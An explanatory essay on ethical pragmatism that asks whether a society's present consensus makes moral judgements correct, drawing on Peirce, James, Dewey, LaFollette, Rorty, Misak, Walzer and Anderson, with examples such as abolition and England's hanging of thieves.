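# Should moral views track society's current consensus? Ethical pragmatism and the comparison of moral with scientific progress

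## What do ethical pragmatists claim about right and wrong?

Ethical pragmatism is the view that moral norms are revisable tools for living together, which people judge and improve through inquiry and experience. It grew out of pragmatism, the American philosophical movement that Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey developed around the turn of the twentieth century. All three held that thinking starts in practice and must be judged by it. Ethical pragmatists think a society should treat its rules about property, punishment or marriage as a physicist treats the best current theory, relying on them but expecting later generations to correct them. Most pragmatists deny that a moral judgement is correct whenever a society currently accepts it, although some readers take this to follow from their view.

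### Basic terms

Whether it is wrong to hunt deer for sport is a question in normative ethics, the part of moral philosophy in which philosophers formulate and defend basic values and tell people what to do. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total good they produce, asks whether the hunter's enjoyment outweighs the deer's interest in going on living. A defender of animal rights replies that no amount of enjoyment matters if the deer has a right to its life. A virtue ethicist asks what sort of character hunting forms. Steven Fesmire's chapter *Ethics reconstructed*, a study of Dewey's moral philosophy, uses the hunting debate to compare these theories. It also distinguishes normative ethics from metaethics, which examines the concepts and ambitions of ethics as a whole. A metaethicist might ask what would make any of these three answers about hunting correct, such as a fact about the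 world, a command of God or the opinion of the hunter's society.

Pragmatism is mainly a metaethical view, so two pragmatists can disagree about whether hunting is wrong and still agree on how to settle the question and how firmly to hold the answer.

Moral realism is the view that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If realism is right, slavery in ancient Athens was wrong even if no Athenian thought so. Moral relativism is the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a society or an outlook, so "slavery is wrong" could be true in one place and false in another, with no further fact about which place is right. Fallibilism, which all pragmatists accept, is the view that any belief, however well supported, may need revision. It concerns confidence and leaves the nature of moral truth open, so a realist can be a fallibilist and accept that there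 may be a moral fact everybody has so far missed.

Accepting a claim is also different from having warrant for it, and both are different from the claim being true. People accept a claim when they rely on it in reasoning and action, and they have warrant for it when their grounds are good enough to accept it now, even if it later proves false. A doctor in 1975 who told patients that stress and excess acid caused their stomach ulcers had decent grounds for accepting that explanation, but a bacterium turned out to cause most stomach ulcers. Somebody who guesses correctly has a true belief without warrant. Moral beliefs can likewise be warranted but false, or true but unwarranted, unless acceptance by a society is all there is to moral truth.

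### From Peirce to Dewey

*The Fixation of Belief* (1877), one of pragmatism's founding texts, describes belief as a habit that shapes action, and doubt as an irritation that people struggle to escape. Peirce called this struggle inquiry and concluded that "the sole object of inquiry is the settlement of opinion." He argued that people who have reached a firm belief are satisfied with it whether it is true or false. They cannot tell which it is while they believe it, but they can ask whether their way of settling opinion will hold up.

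Peirce compared four ways of settling beliefs. The method of tenacity is to pick an answer and avoid whatever might disturb it. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Tenacity fails because people live together, and those who rely on it keep meeting others whose opinions seem as good as their own. Under the method of authority, the state teaches the approved doctrine, keeps people ignorant of its rivals and frightens dissenters into silence. Peirce thought authority vastly better than tenacity and credited it with some of the most majestic achievements in history. But no institution can regulate every opinion. Some people will always notice that other nations and other centuries believed quite different things, and that their own beliefs are only an accident of upbringing.

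Under the a priori method, people talk freely and adopt whatever beliefs seem agreeable to reason. Peirce objected that this turns inquiry into something like the development of taste, which follows fashion. In his example, a man consults only his conscience and concludes that polygamy is licentious. He then learns that Christianity has spread slowly among Hindus, a people of high culture, chiefly because they find the Christian treatment of women immoral. This shows him how much accident has shaped sentiments like his own.

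The method of science is to settle questions by something that human thinking cannot affect. It assumes that real things exist independently of anyone's opinion, and that any person with enough experience who reasons about them long enough will reach the one true conclusion. Peirce added that science is the only one of the four methods that people can apply wrongly. If a doctrine is tested by what the state thinks, for example, the state cannot get it wrong. But he was writing about belief in general, and the essay does not establish that morality has an equivalent of this independent reality.

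In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), an address to the Yale Philosophical Club, James separated three questions that he thought people constantly confused: where moral ideas come from, what words such as "good" and "obligation" mean, and how to rank competing goods. The second is roughly metaethics and the third normative ethics. His answer to the second was that nothing can be good unless it matters to someone. He thought a universe of only rocks and gases would contain nothing better or worse. If it contained one sentient creature, things would be good because the creature felt them to be good, and there would be no standard by which its judgements could be mistaken. Obligations would appear once several creatures took notice of each other's demands. James held that every claim a creature makes creates some obligation, and that there are no obligations without claims.

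The world cannot satisfy every demand, so James's rule was to satisfy as many as possible and to prefer the arrangement that destroys the fewest ideals. He thought societies had long been testing different social arrangements. They had slowly given up polygamy, slavery, judicial torture and arbitrary royal power in response to the complaints these aroused, through "social discoveries quite analogous to those of science." Existing customs had survived this testing, so he told the philosopher to be a conservative and presume in their favour. He even wrote that in ethics, as in physics, the presumption is always that commonly accepted opinions are true.

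James thought present customs could be improved on, although that remark, taken alone, sounds like an endorsement of whatever a society happens to think. He went on to say that present customs had replaced earlier ones and would be replaced in turn by any new order that quieted the remaining complaints without provoking louder ones. Anyone may break a rule and try for something better, he held, provided he is ready to stake his life and character on the result. Ethics, like physics, can have no final truth "until the last man has had his experience and said his say."

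In *William James and Moral Objectivity*, the philosopher Ruth Anna Putnam reads the presumption as defeasible, meaning that good enough reasons can overturn it. She is less satisfied with the rule about demands, because James never explains how to count demands or weigh them against each other. Without that explanation, she argues, he exhorts readers but doesn't give them the standard he promised. She suggests looking for moral objectivity wherever people with conflicting demands reason together towards a solution that is fair to all of them, though she admits this goes beyond his text. On this reading, the "last man" stands for everyone the conversation has to include.

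Dewey (1859–1952) worked the view out most fully. During his lifetime the United States changed from a rural, agricultural country into an urban, industrial one, and he thought its inherited morality suited conditions that no longer existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he gave up the search for a supreme ethical principle and looked for a method of improving value judgements. People need such judgements when their habits stop working, and they test them by acting on them and seeing whether they can endorse the results. Dewey therefore located the grounds for a judgement in human conduct rather than in God's commands, Platonic Forms or pure reason.

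Dewey kept the older theories as sources of evidence. In a 1930 lecture in Paris, which *Ethics reconstructed* treats as a key to his ethics, he traced theories of duty to the demands of communal life, theories of consequences to the ends that individuals pursue, and theories of virtue to other people's approval and disapproval. He argued that these three factors conflict and that none reduces to another, so a thinker who begins from a single principle will miss part of the problem. He also didn't want to turn his own method into a new fixed standard. Because circumstances keep changing and people keep imagining new ways to live, he thought, unlike Peirce, that inquiry has no end point at which the right answers would be settled.

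### LaFollette's account

Hugh LaFollette's *Pragmatic Ethics* (2000) is a compact modern statement of the view and draws heavily on Dewey. For pragmatists, a moral criterion is a tool that sums up what people have learned from experience about which features of an action matter. Later experience may supplant it, it never covers everything, and it does not reliably give a verdict. For example, a woman whose parents taught her not to lie and not to hurt people has two sound rules, but they conflict when the truth will hurt a friend. LaFollette argues that most moral theories instead supply a principle or list of rules and treat it as prior to experience, fixed for all times, complete, and directly applicable to particular cases, all of which pragmatists deny.

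Because LaFollette treats moral criteria only as tools, he can draw freely on several ethical theories. Utilitarianism trains people to notice how their actions affect others. Deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, makes them alert to respect, and contractarianism, which bases morality on agreement, keeps them aware of the need for broad consensus. Consensus is therefore one consideration among several in his ethics.

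In LaFollette's account, most of morality is habit. A habit, in this sense, is an organised disposition, learned from others, that shapes what a person notices and thinks about as well as what she does. For example, when John trips on the pavement, Susan helps him up, while Robin walks by, perhaps without really noticing him. Susan and Robin differ mainly in what they are disposed to see and treat as relevant, and only secondarily in any conscious decision. People inherit such dispositions from parents and neighbours, who inherited and altered them in turn, and LaFollette describes culture as the social transmission of habits. Deliberation affects action mainly indirectly, by reshaping the habits that later guide it.

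He uses his own life as an example. He writes that he grew up a bigot in a land of bigots and took his privileges for the natural order of things. In the early 1960s, black Americans challenged their inferior legal and moral status, which made his habits hard to keep up. He changed gradually, beginning with the thought that black people should be able to drink at the same water fountain as whites. He had learned the prejudice from his society, and a change in that society enabled him to question it.

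The story supports LaFollette's claim that moral learning is social, but it also reveals a tension in his theory. He often explains moral change in evolutionary terms, with habits surviving when they suit their environment. His racist habits suited his early environment well, yet he calls them flaws that he was in no position to see. He must therefore mean more by a better habit than one that suits its environment.

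LaFollette deliberately leaves open what else he means. He thinks some moral habits are better than others, and that people can give reasons for saying so without a formula, just as they can tell a good teacher from a bad one without a formula. There may also be no single best answer. Good writing comes in many styles, and almost anyone can still distinguish it from rambling, imprecise prose. LaFollette thinks that, similarly, several ways of living may be equally good while others are terrible. Where people disagree, he wants open discussion first. If several views survive that discussion, he thinks society should allow what John Stuart Mill called experiments in living, in which people try out a way of life or an institution and judge it by the results.

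LaFollette says social norms partly determine what is genuinely moral because they belong to the environment in which people act. For example, a man who wears a kilt to a funeral in Houston may deeply offend the dead person's family. A few lines later, LaFollette denies that social norms determine right and wrong. The two statements are consistent if a norm counts as a fact about the situation. The mourners' expectations affect whether wearing the kilt is unkind, but not whether unkindness is acceptable. He describes the resulting position as relative without being relativistic.

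### The comparison with science

Ethical pragmatists want people to hold moral norms the way scientists hold hypotheses, living by them while remaining ready to correct them. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis designs instruments and plans experiments around it, but expects a later generation to refine or replace it. James held that the conclusions of ethics, like those of physics, must be open to revision from day to day. Dewey added that a value judgement, like a hypothesis, is also a tool for discovery. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, acting on the judgement brings out new evidence about what is worth valuing.

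The comparison between ethics and science is about how to hold and revise opinions. A pragmatist can make it without claiming that the results of ethics are as secure as those of physics. It also doesn't support the idea that a judgement is correct because people accept it, since hardly anyone believes that about physics. Putnam observes that physics at any given time is a compendium of our best knowledge of the laws of nature. She grants that some laws may hold whatever people think, but our knowledge of them is part of what people think, so it cannot be independent of us in that way.

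Putnam also argues that physics depends on human interests, although philosophers who doubt that ethics is objective often contrast the two on this point. In her view, the interests of scientists and their funders decide which questions physicists pursue, and a taste for simplicity and elegance influences which theories they take seriously. On her account, science is objective because it is in contact with experience and because scientists cooperate and are ready to revise their theories. People can at least aspire to conduct ethics in the same way. Contact with experience is harder to establish for ethics, and Putnam herself raises the objection that nothing in ethics seems to correspond to observation. She answers that people act on their moral judgements and learn from what happens, but concedes that a full defence would take much longer.

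The usual image for this way of holding beliefs is Neurath's boat. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher of the early twentieth century, compared people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea, who can replace any plank but only while standing on the others. In 2005 the philosopher Martin Benjamin applied the image to the gradual change of moral norms. Dewey's account of deliberation has the same structure. A person weighing what to do must rely on some things she already values and does not question at that moment, though she may question any of them on another occasion. On this view, nobody can design a morality from nothing, and the fact that people currently rely on a moral belief does not show that it is right.

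### Three standards

People who call a norm right "by our present lights" may have any of three standards in mind. On the *present-consensus standard*, a moral judgement is correct in a society at a given time if the society's settled opinion at that time endorses it. On the *method standard*, a moral judgement is warranted to the extent that people reached it by good inquiry and it has survived such inquiry since. On the *end-of-inquiry standard*, a moral judgement is true if it would withstand all further experience and argument. This standard adapts Peirce's definition of truth as the opinion that all who investigate are fated to agree on in the end. A pragmatist can hold both the method standard and the end-of-inquiry standard, since the first concerns warrant and the second concerns truth.

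## Can a society's present consensus make a moral judgement correct?

The definition of the present-consensus standard should strictly say "if and only if" instead of "if", because the standard holds that only a society's settled opinion can make a moral judgement correct there. Hardly anyone denies that common opinion is some evidence of what is right, or that customs affect what counts as kind or insulting. The standard is a much stronger claim because it implies that a society's settled moral opinion cannot be wrong.

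The view that a society's present consensus can make a moral judgement correct is a form of moral relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) lists a group's "traditions, convictions, or practices" as the things to which moral truth may be relative. On the present-consensus standard, moral truth is relative to the convictions a society holds now. Among other relativists, Gilbert Harman thinks that judgements about what a person ought to do hold only among people who have implicitly agreed about how to act, and Jesse Prinz ties moral truth to the sentiments of whoever is judging. An objection to the present-consensus standard may not apply to either of their views.

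LaFollette does not accept the present-consensus standard, since he denies that social norms determine right and wrong. He also endorses Mill's remark that even the most warranted beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded." Under the present-consensus standard, nobody could prove a society's settled moral beliefs unfounded, because the consensus would make them correct in that society.

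Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, comes much closer to the standard. In *Dewey and Posner on Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2007), the philosopher Richard Rorty quotes and disputes Posner's view that a culture supplies the criteria for judging the moral claims people make within it. Posner thinks it is provincial for modern people to say they are right about slavery and the ancient Greeks were wrong.

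### The case for consensus

People who argue about polygamy or blood revenge rely on standards they have learned. If one side appeals to individual choice and the other to family honour, each can show that the other's position fails by a standard the other does not accept. Relativists infer that many basic moral disagreements cannot be rationally resolved. They conclude, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* puts it, that no standpoint is uniquely privileged over all the others. If no standpoint has authority over every society, a society's own consensus can seem to be the only authority left.

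Relativism has also appealed to people who want to respect cultural differences. For most of the modern period, Europeans assumed their values were better than those of other cultures. The anthropologist Franz Boas and his students challenged that assumption in the early twentieth century. In 1947, during the United Nations debate about universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's.

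The consensus standard is also easier to check than its rivals. Anyone can compare a judgement with surveys, laws and what people around them tolerate, whereas a utilitarian has to estimate everyone's happiness and a moral realist has to explain how people detect moral facts.

The argument from respect is the weakest of these. "People should tolerate other societies' customs" is itself a moral judgement, so on the present-consensus standard it is correct only where settled opinion endorses it. If an empire's settled opinion favours converting its neighbours by force, then forced conversion is right in that empire by the same standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats tolerance as a separate thesis and reports that most philosophers think deriving it from relativism is a mistake.

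A society's consensus is easy to check, but using it to test moral judgements has the flaw that Peirce noticed in the method of authority, where the test can never go against whoever sets it. People can learn from a poll what their society thinks, which is worth knowing, but they can't learn from it whether those views are right.

The argument that we have no outside standpoint to judge from is better, though it proves less than relativists need. Everyone judges from some standpoint, but it doesn't follow that the standpoint makes the judgement correct, in morality or in physics. Most relativists avoid the comparison with physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually reject the view that all truth is relative, and often contrast morality with the natural sciences, whose objectivity they accept. Ethical pragmatists can't easily use the argument, because they think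 moral and scientific inquiry are alike.

### The reformer objection

The best-known argument against the standard is about people such as the abolitionists, who opposed what their societies accepted.

1. Suppose that a moral judgement is correct in a society at a time if and only if the society's settled opinion then endorses it.
2. A reformer holds a judgement that her society's settled opinion rejects.
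3. Her judgement is therefore incorrect for as long as settled opinion is against her, and her opponents' judgement is correct.
4. If she persuades her society, settled opinion comes to endorse her judgement, which then becomes correct.
5. Only opinion had to change for this to happen, so her victory changed the moral truth and did not reveal it.
6. But reformers argue that a practice is already wrong, and the people they persuade usually conclude that they themselves had been mistaken.
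7. So either reformers and their converts badly misunderstand what they are doing, or the standard is false.

Steps 3 to 5 follow from the standard. A relativist can accept them and say, at step 7, that reformers do misunderstand what they are doing. This reply is harder to accept than it may seem. Imagine a slave-owning village where the consensus is whatever a majority of the 101 free adults believes. One woman opposes slavery and wins over her neighbours one at a time. By the standard, each of her first 49 converts gives up a correct judgement for an incorrect one. The fiftieth creates a majority against slavery, which makes all 51 opponents right. The standard also implies that the reasons she gave them, about whippings and the sale of children, had no bearing on whether slavery was wrong, because the only relevant evidence was how many people agreed.

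Posner's account of reformers fits the standard fairly well. He calls them moral entrepreneurs, who persuade by means other than rational argument. He compares them to arbitrageurs, traders who profit from gaps between prices, because they notice a gap between their society's moral code and its changing environment and persuade the society to adopt a better-adapted code. Rorty replies that Martin Luther King, Betty Friedan and the leaders of the gay rights movement helped to create a changed environment rather than merely detecting one. Posner's comparison also measures codes by something other than what the society thinks of them, since a better-adapted code has that advantage before the society adopts it. He may reply that "better adapted" isn't moral praise, but then his account explains why the reformer won without giving anyone a reason to have agreed with her.

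### Whose consensus?

The standard also requires a single society whose opinion counts, but most people belong to several. Imagine a country of ten million people, seven million of whom think it wrong to smack children. Two million people live in a northern region with its own language and schools, and 1.5 million of them think that a good parent smacks a disobedient child. A northern mother is deciding whether to smack her disobedient son. Smacking him would be wrong by the nation's settled opinion, but not smacking him would be failing him by her region's.

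A defender of the standard might say that the larger group's consensus decides. It is hard to see why size should matter, and by the same principle the world's consensus would override the nation's. If the relevant group is instead whichever one has its own government, smacking becomes right in the north on the day the region secedes, although nothing has changed in any northern household. The defender can also say that smacking is wrong relative to the nation and right relative to the region, and that nothing more needs saying. That position is consistent, but it does not settle whether the mother should smack her son.

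A similar problem arises within a single society. In 1860 about 57 per cent of the people living in South Carolina were enslaved, so saying that South Carolina endorsed slavery leaves out most of its inhabitants. A defender of the consensus standard may answer that enslaved people were not members of the society in the relevant sense. But whether they were entitled to count was a large part of what abolitionists and slaveholders disagreed about. Nobody can apply the standard without first deciding who counts, which is itself a moral judgement.

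### Hanging thieves in England in 1800

In 1800 an English court could sentence a person to death for stealing goods worth forty shillings from a house, or five shillings from a shop. Suppose that Hannah, a Londoner, thought then that hanging people for theft was wrong, and that settled opinion in England was against her. Parliament gradually removed the death penalty for most kinds of theft between 1808 and the 1830s. Suppose also that by the end of that period settled opinion agreed with her.

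On the present-consensus standard, Hannah was wrong in 1800 and the law's defenders were right. If she lived to 1840 without changing her mind, her judgement became correct at some point in between. The standard is less clear about someone today who says that the hangings of 1800 were wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes appraiser relativism, on which the standards that matter are those of the people judging, from agent relativism, on which they are those of the people being judged. Under appraiser relativism, the modern critic is correct, and so were the defenders in 1800 when they approved of the same hangings. Under agent relativism, the critic is mistaken, because the judges and hangmen acted as their society thought right.

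The method standard concerns warrant, so it depends on Hannah's reasons, however few people agreed with her. If she had read Cesare Beccaria's *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), which argues that the certainty of punishment deters people better than its severity, and had checked the argument against what she saw in London, she had good grounds. If she was repeating what her brother had told her, her grounds were weaker. In 1785 the clergyman William Paley defended the law by arguing that it should threaten death for many crimes but that the authorities should execute only a few offenders, so that a few deaths would frighten many thieves. His argument gave his readers some warrant. But Parliament had hardly tried the alternatives, and the poor, who were most likely to be hanged, had almost no say. Hannah could easily have had more warrant than the majority, though the method standard doesn't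 guarantee it.

On the end-of-inquiry standard, Hannah's judgement was true in 1800 if it would withstand all further experience and argument. In that case, her opponents' judgement was false, even though some of them had respectable grounds for it, as did the doctor who blamed ulcers on stress. Later experience favours Hannah's judgement. Parliament stopped hanging thieves, and the collapse of property that some defenders of hanging had predicted did not follow. This is evidence but not proof, because inquiry has not ended.

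English opinion was less settled than supposed here. Jurors in these trials often saved a thief from hanging by finding that the stolen goods were worth 39 shillings when they were plainly worth much more. The jurist William Blackstone called this "pious perjury". Some jurors must have accepted the law in general but balked at applying it to the particular thief in front of them.

### Criticism from within

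The political theorist Michael Walzer builds his account of moral criticism on conflicts of this kind. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), he argues that good critics seldom need a standpoint outside their society. They show that its practices violate values its members already profess. One of his model critics is the prophet Amos, who reminded the Israelites of their covenant when they were cheating the poor. King did something similar in 1963, when he described the Declaration of Independence as a promissory note on which America had defaulted. Hannah could have told her neighbours that a Christian country that valued mercy should not kill a boy over a few shillings, and that its own jurors knew this.

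Tying correctness to a society's deeper commitments answers much of the reformer objection. A reformer can then be right before she wins, and her victory can reveal something her neighbours had overlooked. But this abandons the present-consensus standard, because a society's settled opinion about hanging can be wrong, and so can its opinion of what its deeper commitments require. Nobody could establish those requirements by a survey, so the view also loses the easy test that counted in favour of consensus.

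It also isn't obvious which commitments are deeper. Hannah's opponents could reply that England had always prized secure property, and that sparing thieves was cruel to shopkeepers. Both sides would be quoting the national tradition accurately. To choose between them, Walzer needs a better reading of the tradition, and if "better" partly means morally better, the tradition alone can't settle the dispute.

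The hardest case for Walzer is a society whose deeper commitments support the injustice. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he discussed a caste society whose members all accept its hierarchy. He held that justice there would require distributing goods in line with that shared understanding, though he doubted that people at the bottom ever accept such an order as fully as those at the top claim. His doubt is reasonable, so internal criticism will be available more often than outsiders expect. But if the lower castes really did agree, a reformer would have nothing in the shared understanding to appeal to. Walzer also recognised a thin minimum of morality, including prohibitions on murder and gross cruelty, that nearly all societies share. A critic can appeal to that minimum anywhere, but its authority cannot come from the society she is criticising.

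### Rorty's provincial progress

Rorty agrees with Posner that nobody judges from outside all societies, but denies that this casts doubt on moral progress. He imagines how Dewey would answer Posner, and grants that modern people's belief in their own rightness is provincial. He adds that all their other judgements are too, and asks what other criteria they could use. Galileo needed expensive new optical technology to support the Copernican theory, but that is no reason to doubt the theory. Similarly, modern nations may have needed wealth and luck to do without slaves, and may still have become morally better by doing so.

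In the later lecture, Rorty rejects the present-consensus standard outright, though many readers think he defends it. He gave them some reason to think so in 1979, when he glossed warranted assertion as whatever our peers will let us get away with saying, and seemed to want nothing more from truth. In the lecture he says that consensus helps people recognise truths but does not make beliefs true. He says the lash was always a cruel punishment in the sense of the US Constitution's Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, even though the men who drafted it did not think so. He adds that if people had only ever relied on consensus, they would have had neither Galileo's mechanics nor the civil rights movement. King broke up an old consensus by imagining an alternative that people came to find attractive.

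On this view Hannah was right in 1800, and the reformer objection has no force against it. Rorty's claim that people need nothing beyond their own present standards remains doubtful. Anyone who assesses a moral change has to use the standards she has, but it doesn't follow that those standards are good enough. Rorty himself observes that rational people in the sixteenth century tested astronomical theories against scripture. Anyone content with the standards of that century would have gone on doing so.

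Any society can adopt Rorty's position, including one that brought slavery back and judged, by its own standards, that it had progressed. Rorty would sincerely say that it had become worse, but he also says that nobody will ever be able to prove that any given change was good or bad. If the slaveholders had silenced the people they enslaved, he could object that this violates modern liberal norms. Someone who accepts the method standard could also object that the slaveholders had discarded evidence about the question they were judging. This leaves open whether any criteria of moral progress do more than restate the judge's own values.

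Rorty argued against requiring more than present consensus. An essay in the online magazine Erraticus (2021) quotes him as saying that he "cannot see the practical difference" between seeking beliefs justified to the relevant community of inquirers today and seeking beliefs justified to all future communities. The essay applies this to an argument with a Nazi and raises the question of what practical difference it would make to tell him that his views are objectively wrong. Telling him so would probably not make him more likely to change his mind.

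The difference appears once people agree. Someone who wants only her present community's agreement can stop inquiring when she has it, and a Nazi government would have it once it had killed or frightened off its critics. Rorty could say that a terrorised public is not the relevant community, but then he needs a way of picking the relevant one, which is the problem of the northern mother again. If she instead wants a belief that will hold up before everyone in the future, she has reason to distrust such an agreement, and to keep listening even after an honest one. Rorty ends his lecture hoping that people will look good to their future selves and to future generations, which is hard to distinguish from the larger aim whose point he could not see.

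### The end of inquiry

In *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000), the philosopher Cheryl Misak bases her account of moral truth on the idea that a true belief is one that inquiry could not improve, because experience and argument would not defeat it. The idea comes from Peirce, but she drops his suggestion that investigators are fated to agree. Her account concerns how a belief would fare however far people pursued the question, so it does not require inquiry ever to finish.

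Misak wants an argument against Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi party and held that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. If people only had to justify their views to their own community, Schmitt's community could justify its views too. Misak argues that a person who believes a claim, rather than merely clinging to it, takes it to fit the relevant reasons and experience, and must therefore care about anything that counts against it. Other people's experience may count against it, so someone who shuts a whole class of people out of the discussion fails by a standard he accepted in having beliefs at all. This argument handles the South Carolina case better than the present-consensus standard does, because ignoring what enslaved people knew about slavery was bad inquiry whether or not they were members of the society.

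Schmitt could reply that he doesn't care whether his views are true in this sense. Misak can then say that Schmitt has given up any claim to be right. This is a fair point against him, though it gives him no motive to change.

Peirce doubted that inquiry could be applied to moral life. In a lecture in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1898, he said that science has nothing at stake in practical affairs and its questions can remain open indefinitely, but a person facing a vital decision cannot wait and needs belief, in the sense of a readiness to risk a great deal. He recommended relying on instinct and inherited sentiment rather than reasoning for such decisions, and accepted that this was a conservative position. Peirce gave pragmatists the end-of-inquiry account of truth, but he thus seems to exclude morality from it and to direct people back to the sentiments already common in their society.

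Peirce was talking mainly about how to act, though, and a person who has to act on sentiment today may be acting on a judgement that further inquiry would overturn. He also thought that sentiments grow slowly through experience. Trusting sentiment does not always favour authority, either. The jurors who valued stolen goods at 39 shillings were following their feelings against the statute. Peirce's warning still applies to anyone who offers the end of inquiry as practical guidance, because a juror has to vote before inquiry ends.

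Critics of the standard make the same point more generally when they object that nobody can consult the end of inquiry. A pragmatist can answer that physicists cannot consult the final physics either, and that the standard defines what people are aiming at, while the method standard lets them judge how well they are doing so far. But a pragmatist who gives this answer concedes that the end-of-inquiry standard settles no actual dispute. Paley's readers and Hannah could both say that later generations would vindicate them, and only evidence and argument available in 1800 could have given either of them a reason to say so.

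Moral realists object that Misak's account gets the explanation backwards. They say that slavery is wrong because of what it does to enslaved people, and that good inquirers would condemn it because it is wrong. If their agreement made it wrong, the account would repeat the mistake of the present-consensus standard, with a better-informed society in place of the present one. This objection would damage a theory of what makes moral judgements true, but Misak's account is better read as describing what people commit themselves to when they call a judgement true. On that reading, she can agree with realists that good inquirers would be responding to the suffering of enslaved people.

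A harder objection is that inquiry may not yield one answer. Two groups might reason carefully forever and still disagree about, say, how much more a person owes to her own children than to strangers, perhaps because they met the arguments in a different order. J. David Velleman, another relativist discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that communities construct the kinds of action available to them differently, so two communities may not share enough even to disagree.

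Misak replies that convergence is a hope that guides inquiry, not a prediction. Someone investigating whether hanging thieves is wrong has to proceed as if the question has an answer, since otherwise there would be little point in weighing reasons. But they don't have to believe every moral question has one. Some questions may have several acceptable answers or none, and inquirers can find this out only by looking for an answer and repeatedly failing.

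This is a good reason to keep inquiring, but it is not evidence that there is an answer to find. A detective also has to hope that a case can be solved, even though some cases can't be. Relativists can grant that the hope is useful and still expect the deepest disagreements to remain unresolved. Whether they are right depends partly on how far moral opinions converge when people with different starting points inquire freely.

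## How can a moral judgement be tested by experience?

Free inquiry can improve a moral opinion only if something can count against that opinion. Pragmatists think experience can, because people who act on a judgement may find the results worse than they expected. Dewey gave the fullest account of how this happens. He thought people go through much the same steps whether choosing a dessert or changing a law.

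### Dewey's procedure

Dewey began with valuing, by which he meant liking or disliking something in a way that moves a person to act. An infant turning towards a voice and an adult eating ice cream after dinner out of habit are both valuing something without judging it. Even someone who says "I like ice cream" is only reporting a valuing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She makes a value judgement when she considers whether she ought to value ice cream, which people seldom do until a habit stops working.

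The Encyclopedia's example is a lactose-intolerant woman who gets a stomach ache after eating ice cream. The pain interrupts her habit. She works out that the ice cream is causing it, which turns a vague discomfort into a definite problem. She could give up ice cream, take pills that prevent the symptoms or buy a lactose-free brand. She imagines living with each choice and predicts that the pills would be a nuisance and the lactose-free ice cream would taste just as good. Then she buys the lactose-free ice cream. If she enjoys it and feels well, her judgement has passed a test, and what she wants has changed slightly. If it tastes bad, she may try the pills. If her stomach still hurts, she may have misdescribed the problem.

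In making this judgement, she predicts how the lactose-free ice cream will affect her stomach, which is ordinary biology, and how she will value the result once she has it. She can be wrong about either. The Encyclopedia sums up this kind of judgement as "try it, you'll like it."

Moral judgements usually concern other people, so Dewey counted other people's reactions as evidence, along with the chooser's own enjoyment. New complaints and disapproval from others count against a judgement, as do the chooser's later regrets. Dewey recognised that some complaints are unreasonable and that some regrets only reflect a lingering old habit, but he thought people could also test whether this was true in a particular case.

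English forgery law changed in roughly this way. In the early nineteenth century a forger could hang, and many jurors refused to convict. In 1830 hundreds of bankers petitioned Parliament to end the death penalty for forgery. They expected a milder law to protect them better, because juries would enforce it. Parliament abolished the death penalty for most forgeries in 1832 and for the rest in 1837, and never restored it.

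Dewey wanted institutions that would make such corrections easier. He founded the Laboratory School at the University of Chicago to try out his theories of education. He valued democracy partly because free speech lets people tell officials how policies affect them, and elections let voters remove officials who don't respond. Legislators need such arrangements because, unlike the woman with the stomach ache, they often don't feel the results of their own choices.

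### Experiments in living

LaFollette borrowed the idea of experiments in living from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wanted people to be free to try unusual ways of life as long as they did not harm others, because nobody can be sure what a way of life is worth until somebody has lived it. In "John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living" (1991), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson examined how such an experiment could count against a theory of the good. Her main example is Mill's own youth.

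Mill's father brought him up on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that equal amounts of pleasure are equally good, whatever their source. When Mill was twenty, he imagined that every reform he was working for had come about, and realised that this would not make him happy. He fell into a depression that lasted for months. By Bentham's theory his life was excellent, and he could not tell from the theory what was missing. He began to recover when a French memoirist's account of losing his father moved him to tears, and Wordsworth's poetry later helped him too. He came to believe that a good life includes the cultivation of feeling and that some pleasures are better in kind than others.

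Anderson argues that Mill's experience counted against Bentham's theory much as a failed prediction would. A theory of the good should make sense of the experience of people who live by it, and Mill could explain his breakdown and recovery only after he had changed the theory.

A follower of Bentham could instead blame Mill's exacting father, or the fact that Mill had started Greek at three and worked very hard ever since. We cannot tell from one life which explanation is right. Scientists have the same difficulty when a prediction fails and they must decide whether to blame the theory or the equipment, and they deal with it by running more trials. Mill had a good reason to doubt Bentham, but it would have been weaker if he had known many contented people with the same upbringing.

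### How power biases moral reasoning

Mill suffered the results of his experiment and drew the conclusions himself. Under slavery, most of the people who judged whether the system worked well did not suffer from it. Elizabeth Anderson argues in a podcast interview, *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Examining Ethics, 2018), that powerful people can impose moral rules on others who have little choice but to go along. The rules then favour the powerful, who assume that everybody accepts them. Dewey had similarly argued that people in authority easily assume that what they want is right and seldom find out what others need.

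In 2014 Anderson gave a lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*. As the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts, she opens it with John Newton, the slave-ship captain who became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace". Newton was religious but had no scruples about the trade while he was in it, and he came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. The dates support this account. Newton had a religious conversion in 1748, commanded slave ships after that and left the sea in 1754. He had known the facts for more than thirty years when he published his attack on the trade in 1788, a year after the national campaign against it began.

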